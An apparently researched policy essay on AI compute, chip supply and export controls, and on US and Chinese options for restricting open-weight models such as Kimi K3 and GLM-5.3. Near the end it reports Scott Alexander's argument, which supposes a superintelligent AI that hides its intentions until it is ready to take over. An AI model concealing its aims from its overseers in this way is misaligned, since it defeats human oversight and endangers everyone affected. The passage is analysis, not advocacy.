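Before a long training run, a developer has to choose the model's design, the mixture of data and hundreds of settings. Researchers test their ideas on small models first, but a change that helps a small model may not help a large one. So they repeat the promising tests at several sizes and use the results to predict how the change will affect larger models. Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic quoted by Transformer, says a company needs to be sure it has "algorithmically got the right thing" before it spends heavily on the run.

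These experiments, along with generating training data and building models that nobody releases, take most of the money. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, compared OpenAI's spending in 2024 with figures from two Chinese companies that had just listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange:

| Company | Spending on research compute | Share for final training runs |
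|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| Z.ai | $216 million | 12.3% |
| MiniMax | $141 million | 22.6% |

Each company's figure covers one year, which for the Chinese companies ended in mid to late 2025. The shares are of spending. Experiments leave chips idle more often than a final run does, so their share of the calculations is smaller than their share of the spending.

OpenAI spent 14 times as much as the two Chinese companies combined. Anthropic's compute spending in 2025, including inference, was also more than ten times their combined total, and Epoch AI says the gap with OpenAI was even wider.

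A follower should be able to skip many of these experiments because it can see which ideas worked for the leader, so it should spend a larger share of its research compute on final runs. MiniMax fits this prediction, but Z.ai does not. Leaving MiniMax's video models out of the training total lowers its share to about 12%, although Denain and Wu say this understates the true share. Three companies are too few to show how much a follower saves, but MiniMax and Z.ai both still spent most of their research compute on something other than final runs.

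A regulator that watches only for very large training runs would miss the experiments that made up most of OpenAI's research spending, because a company can divide them into thousands of smaller jobs. A limit on the total number of chips would cover the experiments too.

### One copy and ten thousand agents

Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, and Moonshot designed it to run with weights stored at four bits each:

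(2.8 × 10¹²) × 4 bits ÷ 8 = 1.4 × 10¹² bytes, or 1.4 terabytes

An H100 chip has 80 gigabytes of memory, so the weights alone fill 18 chips. The model also needs working memory for the text it is processing. At the H100's original price of $34,000, 18 chips cost about $610,000. Renting them at $2 an hour each costs about $26,000 a month, although rental prices rose about 30% in early 2026.

Users have found ways to run Kimi K3 on less hardware. QuantTrio's *Kimi-K3-Cubic-2.5Bit* compresses most of the weights to 2.5 bits, so the model fits on one server with eight H200 chips. Such coarse rounding usually reduces accuracy somewhat. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* page on Dell's model site lists the full model as compatible with an off-the-shelf server that uses Nvidia's newer B300 chips. A small company can therefore own a copy of one of the best open models, and nobody can stop the company from running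 it.

A thousand separate copies would take 18,000 H100s, which would cost over $600 million. But one copy can serve many users or agents at once. The slow part of generating text is fetching the weights from memory, and once a chip has fetched them, it can use them for many conversations. Moonshot recommends at least 64 chips for each installation partly because larger groups of chips share the weights across conversations more efficiently.

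In September 2026, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Live Science reported in *Why would you ruin your career?* that about 10,000 AI agents had found it in 88 hours, a combined 880,000 hours of work, or about a century.

Running 10,000 agents on Kimi K3, each writing 50 tokens a second, would take about 10¹⁷ operations a second, since K3 needs about 2.1 × 10¹¹ operations per token. If an H100 chip generates text at a fifth of its training speed, that would require around 1,300 chips. Renting them for 88 hours at $2 an hour each would cost about $230,000, and running them all year would cost $23 million. A million agents would need 130,000 chips and $2.3 billion a year. The real figures would be higher, because agents also read long documents and program files.

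A medium-sized company could afford the four-day run if it could find the chips, but it could not obtain the model OpenAI used, which was stronger than K3 and may have needed far more computing per agent. At the scale of the Navier–Stokes project, access to the best model was probably harder to get than the chips to run a weaker one. For anyone who wants to run a million agents, getting enough chips becomes a serious obstacle.

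Finding spare capacity can also be difficult. Moonshot soon ran out of chips to serve K3 and put new subscribers on a waiting list, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's Moonshot AI reportedly used Nvidia Blackwell chips for training Kimi K3*. Other companies could host the model once its weights were public, which probably eased the shortage. Epoch AI estimated in November 2026 that the world's capacity for running agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing capacity had grown 2.6-fold.

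### Few suppliers and few large sites

The supply of advanced chips is closer to a physical bottleneck than Narayanan and Kapoor suggest when they argue that AI has no equivalent of the enriched uranium in a nuclear bomb. One company, TSMC, makes nearly all of the leading AI chips, mostly in Taiwan. Three companies, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, make most of the high-bandwidth memory these chips need, and only ASML, in the Netherlands, makes the most advanced machines for printing circuits. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) reports that Nvidia designed the chips that supply over 66% of the world's AI computing capacity. According to Epoch AI, four chip designers (Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon) bought more than 90% of the high-bandwidth memory by value in 2025, and a similar share of the advanced packaging that joins it to the processor.

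Because compute is scarce, a government that wants to know who could train a frontier model, or to stop someone from doing it, can start with a short list of factories, chip buyers and data centres. Large sites are also easy to see. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) follows the construction of a Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia through satellite images. Epoch AI inferred from spinning cooling fans and cars parked outside that one building had started operating. It estimates that the site has cost $6.4 billion, draws 170 megawatts and holds the equivalent of 81,000 H100s. The largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, has about 14 times that capacity.

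Chips are harder to control than uranium in some ways. Companies had shipped roughly 20 million of them by late 2025, and a satellite image cannot show whether a chip is being used to train a language model or to select advertisements. But chips go out of date. Epoch AI found that developers stopped using leading chips for frontier training a median of 3.9 years after release. A country that lost access to new chips would not stay at the frontier for long with its old ones, although it could still use them to run models.

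The leading AI companies also use less than half of the world's AI compute. At the end of 2025, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta's AI laboratory and SpaceX's AI division together used the equivalent of about 6.1 million H100s. That was under 40% of the roughly 16 million in operation, by the central estimate in Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Smaller AI companies, companies that host open models, and the software that recommends videos and posts account for much of the rest. The owners of those chips could use some of them to train a frontier model.

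The leading companies' share of the world's compute will probably rise. If the top two had 20% and quadrupled their supply every year while the world total tripled, they would have 40% after about two and a half years. Leading companies also rent compute from one another. In 2026, Anthropic agreed to pay SpaceX up to $15 billion a year to use all of the Colossus 1 data centre and part of Colossus 2.

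Whether there are few enough organisations to govern depends on the compute threshold a government sets. The first model that Epoch AI believes took more than 10²⁶ FLOP to train was xAI's Grok 3, in February 2025. If trends continue, Epoch AI projects about 30 such models by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. A fixed threshold would soon cover many developers, while one that rises with the frontier would cover only a few but let dangerous abilities from earlier frontier models spread.

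### AI systems that do AI research

More chips now also let a company run more AI models as researchers. Models write much of the code at leading companies and run some of the experiments. If their work produces a better model, which then does better research, the companies with the most compute could pull further ahead even if everyone's share of the world's chips stayed the same. In April 2026 Epoch AI thought the effect might be noticeable but was not yet decisive, and expected that to change within a few years. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* reports that by October, OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at public prices, was doubling roughly every month. That rate cannot last long, since a year of it would multiply their use about 4,000-fold.

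If a leader has 2.5 times as much effective compute as a follower, and both increase their effective compute 12-fold a year, the lag formula puts the follower a little over four months behind. If AI researchers then doubled the leader's growth rate to 24-fold a year but did nothing for the follower, the leader would have five times as much effective compute as the follower after one year, and the lag would be about six months. After two years, the leader would have ten times as much, and the lag would be about nine months.

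The evaluation group METR published three pieces of evidence about such a speed-up in November 2026, but none is conclusive. The most direct is *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), for which Anthropic gave METR's staff unusual access. Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence that METR's staff had found most informative, because it "could accelerate other AI developers". METR reports that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to read it. Still, the redactions suggest that Anthropic has methods it thinks its competitors would want.

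In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) tested public models on the skills that AI research requires. They found that models are improving rapidly at these skills, which are also becoming harder to measure.

OpenAI published the pretraining loss of 13 of its models. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts unseen text after its main training run, so lower is better. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fits two straight lines to these results. They show the loss falling by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year since, about seven times as fast.

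AI-assisted research is one possible cause of the sudden jump. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, proposes a more ordinary one that requires no help from AI. On this account, OpenAI had failed to scale up its main training runs for about two years and solved the problem in early 2026. It could then apply two years of human research and a large stock of unused computing capacity all at once. This fits what OpenAI's president has said about the period, and it would mean that progress may not continue at this pace. In either case, OpenAI needed a great many chips to make the improvement.

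Better methods may have contributed more than additional chips. A METR employee quoted by Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, says that a very large part of the speed-up in AI research seems to come from using compute more efficiently. This would give the leaders less lasting protection, because methods, unlike chips, can leak. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published his company's own curve on 4 December. Kaplan (2026) points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that pretraining loss misses some of the progress because it does not reflect the reinforcement learning that comes afterwards.

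Followers can use AI in their research too. Moonshot says that late in Kimi K3's development, an early version of the model did most of the team's work on optimising kernels, the small programs that tell a chip how to carry out a calculation. A company with a tenth of the chips can run only about a tenth as many such assistants, but it still makes progress, unlike the follower in the example.

### Smuggled and rented chips

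The US has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, but Chinese companies have found ways around the rules. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate would be about a third of China's total compute. A single company with all those chips in working order could carry out four training runs the size of Grok 4's at once.

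Bloomberg's *US Said to Suspect Nvidia Chips Smuggled to Alibaba Via Thailand* (2026) reports that US officials suspect a company central to Thailand's national AI effort of helping to smuggle servers worth billions of dollars to China. Alibaba was allegedly one of several final customers.

In July 2026 the White House accused Moonshot of obtaining restricted chips and of distilling Anthropic's models (Chow, 2026, *Trump tech official accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*). Michael Kratsios said the company had bought servers with Nvidia's GB300, which uses advanced Blackwell chips, and had "accessed GB300s in Thailand" (The Next Web, *White House accuses Moonshot of distilling Anthropic’s Fable to build Kimi K3*). The Commerce Department was already investigating whether companies like Moonshot were getting advanced American chips (Schwartz, *U.S. Investigates Chinese AI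 Companies’ Access to Chips Amid Moonshot Accusations*).

Buying the chips would have broken US rules, but renting them in another country was legal at the time. Tom's Hardware, relaying a report by The Information, gives a different location, though both accounts could be true. Unnamed sources said Moonshot had trained K3 on Blackwell chips in the data centres of two Chinese companies.

If the reports are accurate, the US has failed to keep its best chips away from a leading Chinese developer, and that is a real failure of control over the frontier. But the reports also say that the company had to borrow scarce chips from two suppliers, neither of which had enough. Epoch AI's estimates also imply that all of China had the equivalent of about two million H100s at the end of 2025, only slightly more than OpenAI alone used.

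### China's own chips

Huawei is China's leading designer of AI chips. Epoch AI expects it to make about 1.5 million in 2026, compared with 5.9 million for Nvidia. Huawei's chips are also much weaker, so its output would be equivalent to about 880,000 H100s and Nvidia's to 23 million. Across the range of Epoch AI's estimates, Huawei would make at most 6% as much computing power as Nvidia.

China's AI chipmakers are mainly short of high-bandwidth memory. Huawei has relied partly on foreign memory that it stockpiled or smuggled, and Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026. If Huawei used only Chinese memory, its output could stay at around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. Even if it smuggled in ten times as much usable memory as China makes in 2028, its output would rise to only about 11% of Nvidia's. China's chip factories also lack the most advanced machines for printing circuits. Huawei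 plans to stack circuits vertically to pack more into each chip, but its first AI chip made that way is not due until 2030, two years after Nvidia expects to do something similar.

These comparisons are about who is likely to lead, and they can make China's position look weaker than it is. In under a month, the Horinger site alone could in theory do as much computing as GPT-5's training is estimated to have used. In practice, Huawei's chips would take longer because their software is less mature and they spend more time idle. Even so, a shortage of domestic chips would not stop China from training a model on the scale of 2025's leading ones.

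Fortune (2026) reports that Meituan, a Chinese company best known for food delivery, released LongCat 2.0 in June 2026 and said it had trained the model using only Chinese chips. LongCat 2.0 has 1.6 trillion parameters, as many as DeepSeek V4-Pro. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* raises the question of whether Meituan's account of using a cluster of 50,000 Chinese chips is technically plausible. The difficult part is keeping so many chips working together, because the cluster would have had enough raw computing power. V4-Pro's main training run would have needed about 3,100 H100s for 90 days, and 50,000 chips with half an H100's performance would be equivalent to 25,000 H100s.

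A researcher at another Chinese company, cited by Tom's Hardware, said that training a frontier model on domestic chips was difficult or impossible and that buyers had to wait months for the chips. Epoch AI expects Chinese developers to prefer Western chips for training for at least the next few years, but thinks they could use domestic ones at extra cost when they have no choice.

The US could also close much of the gap by allowing chip sales to China. If it let Nvidia sell China three million H200 chips in 2026, China would gain more AI computing power than it could make domestically until 2028 or 2029, according to the Council on Foreign Relations.

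Tang Jie, the head of Z.ai (also known as Zhipu AI), has said of Chinese and American AI that "the truth may be" that "the gap is actually widening". Tang has a reason to call for more chips, but also has a reason not to admit that the gap is widening, because Z.ai sells models against American competitors. Epoch AI, which quotes the remark, tentatively thinks the compute gap has not changed much so far. It doubts that the gap will narrow much in the next two or three years and is much less certain about the longer run.

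### Training at several sites

A developer can also divide a training run among several data centres, which would make it harder to find. Each site processes its own share of the text and calculates how every weight should change, and the sites then combine their results. For a model the size of K3, at two bytes per parameter, each site would have to send 5.6 terabytes. This would take almost two minutes over a connection of 400 gigabits a second, during which the chips might have completed several more steps. To avoid the delay, developers can let each site train separately for many steps before combining the results, but this makes the model somewhat worse or the training somewhat less efficient.

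Moonshot reportedly linked servers in different data centres to train K3, and Epoch AI suggests that more developers may do this as they run out of ways to lengthen their training runs. Linking data centres is a more practical version of Jeremy Howard's idea of training over the internet, because it uses a few professional sites instead of millions of home computers.

Splitting a training run across several sites makes it harder to spot but does not reduce the number of chips it needs. A run that needs 160,000 H100s could use 16 sites with 10,000 chips apiece. Each site would draw a little over ten megawatts, which is much less conspicuous than one site drawing 160. The developer would still have to buy or rent all 160,000 chips from a small number of suppliers, so sales records would be more useful than satellite images for finding the run.

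### Breakthroughs that save compute

A new method could reduce the need for chips much more suddenly than the steady gains of recent years have. Epoch AI does not rule out a breakthrough on the scale of reasoning models that would let a company with a tenth of the compute catch up. Companies with less compute have a strong incentive to look for one. They may also take more risks, because their runs are many times smaller and a failed experiment costs them less money.

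Most major advances have nevertheless come from companies with plenty of compute. Epoch AI credits OpenAI and Google with modern transformer language models, scaling laws and reasoning models. Testing whether an idea works at a large scale takes a lot of chips, so a company without them may not be the first to show that its own idea works.

If a breakthrough allowed 1,900 chips to do what now takes 160,000, many more organisations could build a model at today's frontier, and watching the largest data centres would no longer reveal every organisation doing so. OpenAI and Google could use the same method with far more chips once they learned of it, so the breakthrough would not necessarily put a small developer in the lead.

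## What governments and companies can still control

A government that wants to restrict an AI model can act when the developer buys chips, trains the model or decides whether to publish the weights. It can also act on the companies that host or distribute the weights, and on the people who use them. Publishing the weights makes hosting and use much harder to control, but it has little effect on control of chips, because they are physical goods.

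### Chips

The United States relies mainly on chip controls to slow China's AI companies, but it keeps changing how strict they are. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued a rule requiring licences to export advanced chips to most of the world. The Trump administration rescinded it in May and loosened other restrictions in December, according to the newsletter AI Central. In January 2026 the Commerce Department stopped refusing all exports of Nvidia's H200 chips to China and began reviewing them case by case. IST's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* describes this as reopening a pathway for sales.

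Some members of Congress want exported chips to be easier to trace. The Chip Security Act, which Congress took up in March 2026, would put tracking technology in them. One way to do this relies on the speed of light. A trusted server sends the chip a question that only that chip can answer, and times the reply. Signals cannot travel faster than 300,000 kilometres a second, so if the reply takes *t* seconds,

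distance ≤ 300,000 × *t* / 2 kilometres.

A reply within 10 milliseconds must come from less than 1,500 kilometres away. A smuggler can delay the reply but cannot speed it up, so a chip in Shanghai could not appear to be in Singapore unless someone had extracted its secret key. The check would show where a chip is but not who is renting it. Chinese developers also rent advanced chips abroad, and IST reports growing congressional interest in restricting remote access through cloud companies.

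Open weights barely affect chip controls. Smuggling, overseas chip rentals and Washington's own reversals have weakened them far more. AI Central argues that the reversals have taught Chinese planners that they cannot depend on American chips, which gives them a reason to develop their own whatever Washington does next. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published on 2 December 2026, describes a choice between bargaining with Beijing over the controls and enforcing them robustly, but calls a middle path more likely than either. Even with these gaps, the controls have helped to keep Anthropic and OpenAI in the lead, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026).

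### Training

Governments can also require developers to get permission for large training runs, report them, or test the resulting models. In October 2023 President Biden ordered companies to report runs of more than 10²⁶ FLOP. President Trump revoked the order when he returned to office in January 2025.

The European Union's AI Act uses a lower threshold. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer must then test the model, reduce the risks, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents. Open models are exempt from some of the Act's paperwork unless they pose systemic risk. By the usual rule of thumb for estimating compute, DeepSeek V4-Pro's main training run took 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, just under the threshold, but later stages of training also count and may have pushed it over. Kimi K3, at very roughly 2.1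 × 10²⁵ FLOP, is above it.

The EU AI Act applies to foreign developers that offer their models in the EU. A Chinese company with European customers therefore has a reason to comply, but one with no European customers might ignore a fine. The European Commission can also ask a developer to withdraw or recall a model. If the model is open, that would remove only the developer's own download page, not the copies other people already have.

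A much stricter rule would stop frontier training altogether. danielms argues that this would not require a ban on open weights as long as so few companies have the chips to train a stronger model. People could keep using the models they already have, and inspectors would look for tens of thousands of chips in data centres rather than files on laptops.

A long halt would be harder to enforce, because better algorithms would keep reducing the compute needed to train a forbidden model. Suppose governments banned training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP, which would take about 32,000 H100s running for 90 days. If training efficiency improved threefold a year, after four years they would have to lower the limit to about 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP to keep out the same models. A run of that size would need only about 400 H100s over the same 90 days. Efficiency would still improve during a halt, though probably more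 slowly, because researchers need large experiments to find and test new methods.

If the United States alone stopped training new models, Chinese companies could probably match today's public American models within several months and then pass them. A lasting halt would therefore need China's agreement. AsiaOne reports that the two governments have agreed to keep humans in control of nuclear-weapons decisions, and that in September 2026 they set up a dialogue on advanced AI and a channel for communicating about incidents. They are still a long way from a treaty on training.

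### The decision to publish

Governments can apply a rule to every copy of a model only until its weights are published. US governments have mostly chosen not to intervene at that point. In July 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, part of the Commerce Department, advised against restricting open weights because it found too little evidence that they added enough risk to justify doing so. It recommended that the government monitor the models and be ready to act if the evidence changed.

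The export rule of January 2025 took a similar approach. Besides covering chips, it required companies to get a licence before sending abroad the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. It exempted published weights and closed models less powerful than the best open one. According to an article in Tech Policy Press, the rule exempted published weights because nobody can contain them once they have spread around the world. The article adds that the Commerce Department does not currently enforce the licence requirement for closed weights.

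In August 2025, Michael Kratsios of the White House suggested that the administration opposed export controls on open models. He contrasted this with the previous year, when "policymakers in DC were debating a ban" (Export Compliance Daily's *White House Official* (2025)).

In 2026 the Trump administration began to intervene in the release of closed models. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI…* (Conner, 2026) describes a June executive order that called for a voluntary framework for giving the government access to companies' top models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaimed any licensing requirement. But on 12 June the Commerce Department used export law to restrict Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which stayed offline until 1 July. OpenAI also initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Conner regards this as a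 licensing system in practice.

The order to Anthropic was an "is informed" letter, which lets the Commerce Department impose a licence requirement on one company by notifying it, without issuing a general rule. A Harvard Law Review blog essay discusses whether a company has exported anything when a foreigner sends its model a prompt and gets an answer. The weights stay in the United States, and only text crosses the border. According to the law firm Mayer Brown (2026), the department's view that access counts as an export is novel, and the department may also have treated a model itself, rather than its weights or source code, as controlled technology for the first time.

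However the courts answer these questions, the order worked only because Anthropic had kept the weights to itself. The government therefore has the most power over developers that have kept the most control of their models. Khawam concludes that export controls can still reduce the risks of open models, but only if they target the right chokepoints.

Commentators in Lawfare pointed out that Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.2 the day after the order. They consider it a fallacy that the United States can stay ahead by denying its best models to rivals. The timing was embarrassing for the US government, but GLM-5.2 was about six months behind the frontier and was not a substitute for the restricted models. For 19 days, the order kept foreigners from using abilities that no open model offered, though it also kept Anthropic's American customers from using them.

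Early government access would matter more for an open model than for a closed one, because those 30 days would be the testers' only chance to stop a dangerous model from spreading. But the administration has not published the framework, and Conner lists which models it covers as an unresolved question, so outsiders can't be sure how it treats open weights. Another article in Tech Policy Press calls a ban on open models "a terrible idea" but argues that their developers, like those of closed models, should have to reduce foreseeable risks to acceptable levels.

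The First Amendment may limit how far the US government can control model weights. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights count as speech, but argues that any licensing system should include First Amendment protections anyway. US courts faced a similar question in the 1990s, when the government required licences to export encryption software. In 1999, a panel of federal appeal judges ruled that the source code was speech and the licensing system unconstitutional. The court later withdrew that ruling to rehear the case, and the government loosened its rules before a final decision.

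Source code is easier to defend as speech than weights are, because programmers write and read code to exchange ideas, while no one can read 2.8 trillion numbers. But researchers do learn from weights by studying and altering them, so there is some case for treating weights as speech too. When a US government requires permission before people may speak, courts generally expect clear standards, a quick decision and prompt access to a judge. A secret letter that immediately stopped someone from publishing would be hard to reconcile with those requirements.

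Companies can also choose not to release their models openly. Mark Zuckerberg wrote in July 2025 that Meta would have to be careful about what it chose to open-source, and IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, has described a "cautious recalibration" of the company's earlier openness. Alibaba also moved back towards closed releases in early 2026. A company that gives its best model away has to make money from something else, so commercial pressure may reduce the supply of open models without any law. However, one well-funded company could maintain that supply.

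### What Beijing controls

Opponents of American restrictions often point out that US rules do not bind developers in other countries. The leading open models now come from China, so a US law against publishing weights would not cover most of them. A Just Security article argued that shutting down American open-weight development would probably not slow China and would steer the rest of the world towards Chinese models.

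The objection is strong against a purely American rule, but it assumes that China will not restrict its own developers. Beijing showed that it might on 16 October 2026, when it proposed adding 23 AI technologies to its list of banned and restricted exports. The Ministry of Commerce's announcement of the plan, *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (2026), requires companies to register before exporting any of the listed technologies, even though the list is still a draft. They must state the recipient, destination, purpose and expected value. The rule also covers exports that had already begun.

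China's draft export-control list would ban exports of technology that uses AI to generate and mutate malicious code, and restrict exports of technology that uses AI to find software vulnerabilities, according to *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》* (Xie and Huang, 2026), a report for the state news agency Xinhua. *DeepSeek and MiniMax cleared to take AI models abroad, state media says* (2026) reports that the list would also ban exports of large models trained on what China classes as "core data" and restrict exports of those trained on "important data", whatever their size.

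But the ministry plans to make open releases easy. Companies that open-source AI technology would get automatic licences, usually as soon as they apply, and the rules would not cover technology that is already public. A social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster reported that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and obtained the right to open-source their models by late October.

The United States and China control nearly opposite things. The United States exempted published weights in its 2025 rule, then treated access to Anthropic's hosted models as an export. China would require a licence to install a restricted model abroad, but would not control access through websites, apps and programming interfaces. The American approach gives the government power over services that a company can switch off, while the Chinese approach would let the government stop weights from leaving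 the country.

The vulnerability clause could become important because GLM-5.3, a general model, is also very good at finding software flaws. If officials decided that publishing its successor would export a restricted technology, they could choose whether to grant the licence instead of issuing it automatically. They have not said they will. In her Straits Times column *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* (2026), Catherine Thorbecke concludes that Beijing is not shutting off the supply now but is making clear that it can. CNAS wrote in *A Closing Door on Open Weights?*, also from October, that the draft signalled a potential shift in Beijing's long embrace of open models.

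In July, Chinese officials talked with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about restricting foreign access to the most advanced models, according to AsiaOne. That month Xi Jinping gave a speech that many people read as a promise to keep models open. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, points out that Xi also called for "security and controllability" in it. Webster thinks Beijing wants both openness and control and has not yet decided how to balance them.

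Whether some supplier will always release the next open-weight model depends partly on Beijing's permission. China has reasons to keep allowing releases, since open models win it foreign users and influence. It also has reasons to stop them, because foreign criminals can use GLM-5.3 against Chinese companies as easily as against American ones. The Lawfare article rejects the idea that the United States cannot risk regulating AI because China will not. The October draft supports the article's position, but it does not show that the two governments would restrict the same things or act at the same time.

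### Hosting and distribution

*Where the Weight Lies* (Tridgell, Sharma and Meyers, 2026) examines what a ban on open-weight models would look like and whether anyone could implement it. Whether a ban is practical depends on whom it covers. A government could easily stop its own leading developers from publishing model weights, because there are only a few of them. It could also order websites and cloud companies within its borders to remove particular models. A ban on private possession would be far harder to enforce, because officials would have to search people's computers for files that are easy to rename, encrypt and hide.

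American officials have considered acting against companies that host AI models. In July 2026, after Moonshot published Kimi K3, proposals circulated in Washington to make companies liable for hosting Chinese models, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said sanctions were "on the table", according to a separate Lawfare article. In *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models*, Uren (2026) wrote that the administration seemed certain to add some Chinese technology companies to the Entity List.

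The Entity List restricts what suppliers may send to a listed company, such as chips and software, but it does not stop Americans from downloading what the company has published. Listing Moonshot might make its next model harder to train, but Kimi K3 would remain available to download.

Sanctions or liability for hosts could affect current use, because a model as big as Kimi K3 needs at least 18 H100s at its normal precision, which many users could not afford. They would have to find a foreign host or choose a smaller model. But a group with enough money could rent the chips and run the model itself. A foreign host could also serve customers everywhere, and might welcome those that American companies had turned away.

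A government could instead ask hosts to act more like the developers of closed models by checking who their large customers are, looking for signs of misuse and banning offenders. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) opposes export controls but argues that the firms that provide access to models are often best placed to deal with misuse. These measures would cover people who rent large amounts of computing, including anyone who wants to run thousands of agents, but would not affect private copies.

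Checks on everyone who downloads a model would be much more damaging. A Just Security article on export controls warns that requiring developers to verify their users would destroy the open access that makes the models useful and do little about domestic misuse. It recommends deciding model by model instead. The checks would probably also fail to keep models from unverified users, since one verified user could post the file elsewhere, as happened with LLaMA.

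A rule on hosting services would affect most users of the largest open models, but only until a similarly capable model can run on a home computer, perhaps a year later.

### Use

The law can punish harmful conduct regardless of which model somebody used. The US Take It Down Act of 2025 makes it a crime to publish intimate images of real people without their consent, including images made with AI. It also requires platforms to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request. Because the law targets publication, enforcing it doesn't require anyone to find out whether an image came from a closed service or a copy of Stable Diffusion on a home computer. Platforms can also remove an image much more easily than governments can take an open model out of circulation.

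Punishment works best against people whom the police can find and who fear being caught. It is less useful against a ransomware gang in a country that protects it, and may not deter someone who wants to release a pathogen. Governments can reduce these dangers in other ways, such as by screening orders for synthetic DNA or requiring hospitals to install security updates. None of these measures depends on controlling the model, so open weights do not make them futile. But they cost money even when nobody attacks, and stronger models may make them inadequate.

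### Should governments restrict open weights now?

Twenty-five companies and organisations signed NVIDIA's letter defending open models, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), on 24 July 2026. They included Microsoft, Meta, IBM, Hugging Face and the security company CrowdStrike, and more than 200 others joined later. The signatories argued that open weights let universities and small businesses use advanced AI without paying frontier prices, keep customers from being locked into one supplier, and spread the benefits beyond a few companies. They wanted the government to help start-ups and researchers get computing power and to avoid "premature restrictions".

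The signers admitted that developers cannot control weights after release and that altered versions are hard to trace or reverse, but they did not conclude that control is futile. They argued that restricting open models would make people less safe, because attackers will have advanced AI and defenders need comparable models. They also pointed out that closed models can be breached or fail in ways outsiders cannot see.

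Many of the signers have a commercial interest. Nvidia sells chips to anyone who runs an open model, and Hugging Face distributes the weights. Still, the best recent example of the defensive argument comes from Hugging Face, which used GLM-5.2 during the July breach after closed models would not help. Defenders who find attack code on a server need a model that will discuss it.

A closed-model company could solve part of this problem by approving trusted defenders in advance, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview. But a victim that hasn't been approved cannot wait for approval during a breach, and in this case one of the companies Hugging Face would have had to ask, OpenAI, had caused the incident. The example shows that defenders need quick access to a model that will cooperate, and running an open model on their own machines is the surest way to get it. It is weaker evidence that open models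 make defenders as capable as attackers, since the best open models remain months behind the frontier. Attackers can also use GLM-5.2.

Anthropic did not sign the letter. Scott Alexander wrote on his blog, Astral Codex Ten, that the company supported "open-weights models that don't have dangerous capabilities". He also noted that the industry expected open models to have dangerous hacking abilities within a year. Soon afterwards, Anthropic researchers reported strong hacking abilities in GLM-5.3. Anthropic's condition does not call for a ban on all open models, but it could exclude the best ones unless developers find a way to remove those abilities. No one could tell which models meet the condition without a clear threshold and a trusted tester.

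Alexander expects governments to restrict open weights eventually but opposes campaigning for it now. In Alexander's view, people hate paying to prepare for a disaster and then overreact after the first one, so campaigners should demand action in advance only when the first visible harm would come too late. A takeover by a superintelligent AI meets that test because the AI would hide its intentions until it was ready. Criminal hacking would not meet it, because the hacking would cause billions of dollars in damage and governments would step in long before the internet collapsed.

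Alexander makes the same argument, less confidently, about biological attacks. Most past attempts by terrorists killed nobody. AI will make such attacks twice as effective before it makes them a thousand times more effective, and one small AI-assisted attack would make governments panic. Alexander also thinks that a campaign against open weights would fail and use up political goodwill, because they have a strong coalition behind them. Open models are also the only AI that users can truly own, a benefit Alexander wants to preserve if possible.

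Alexander acknowledges that the plan has a weakness, which is that there may be no small attack in time. Suppose terrorists attempted biological attacks twice a year on average, at random times, and that within six months AI went from doubling their effectiveness to multiplying it a thousandfold. The chance of no attempt in those six months would be e⁻¹, or about 37%. If AI also doubled the number of attempts, as Alexander thinks it might, the chance would fall to e⁻², or about 14%. The rates are made up, but the example shows that the plan depends heavily on how quickly the danger grows.

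Waiting has another drawback that Alexander's essay does not address. A ban after the first serious attack could stop the release of the next model, but it could not recall the one the attacker used, or any stronger models published during the investigation. This may be tolerable for hacking, because companies can patch their software and restore their data, and each newly patched flaw makes the old model a little less dangerous. There is no equivalent of a software update to protect people from a biological weapon designed with an open model's help, so a government takes a much larger risk by waiting for proof in biology than in hacking.
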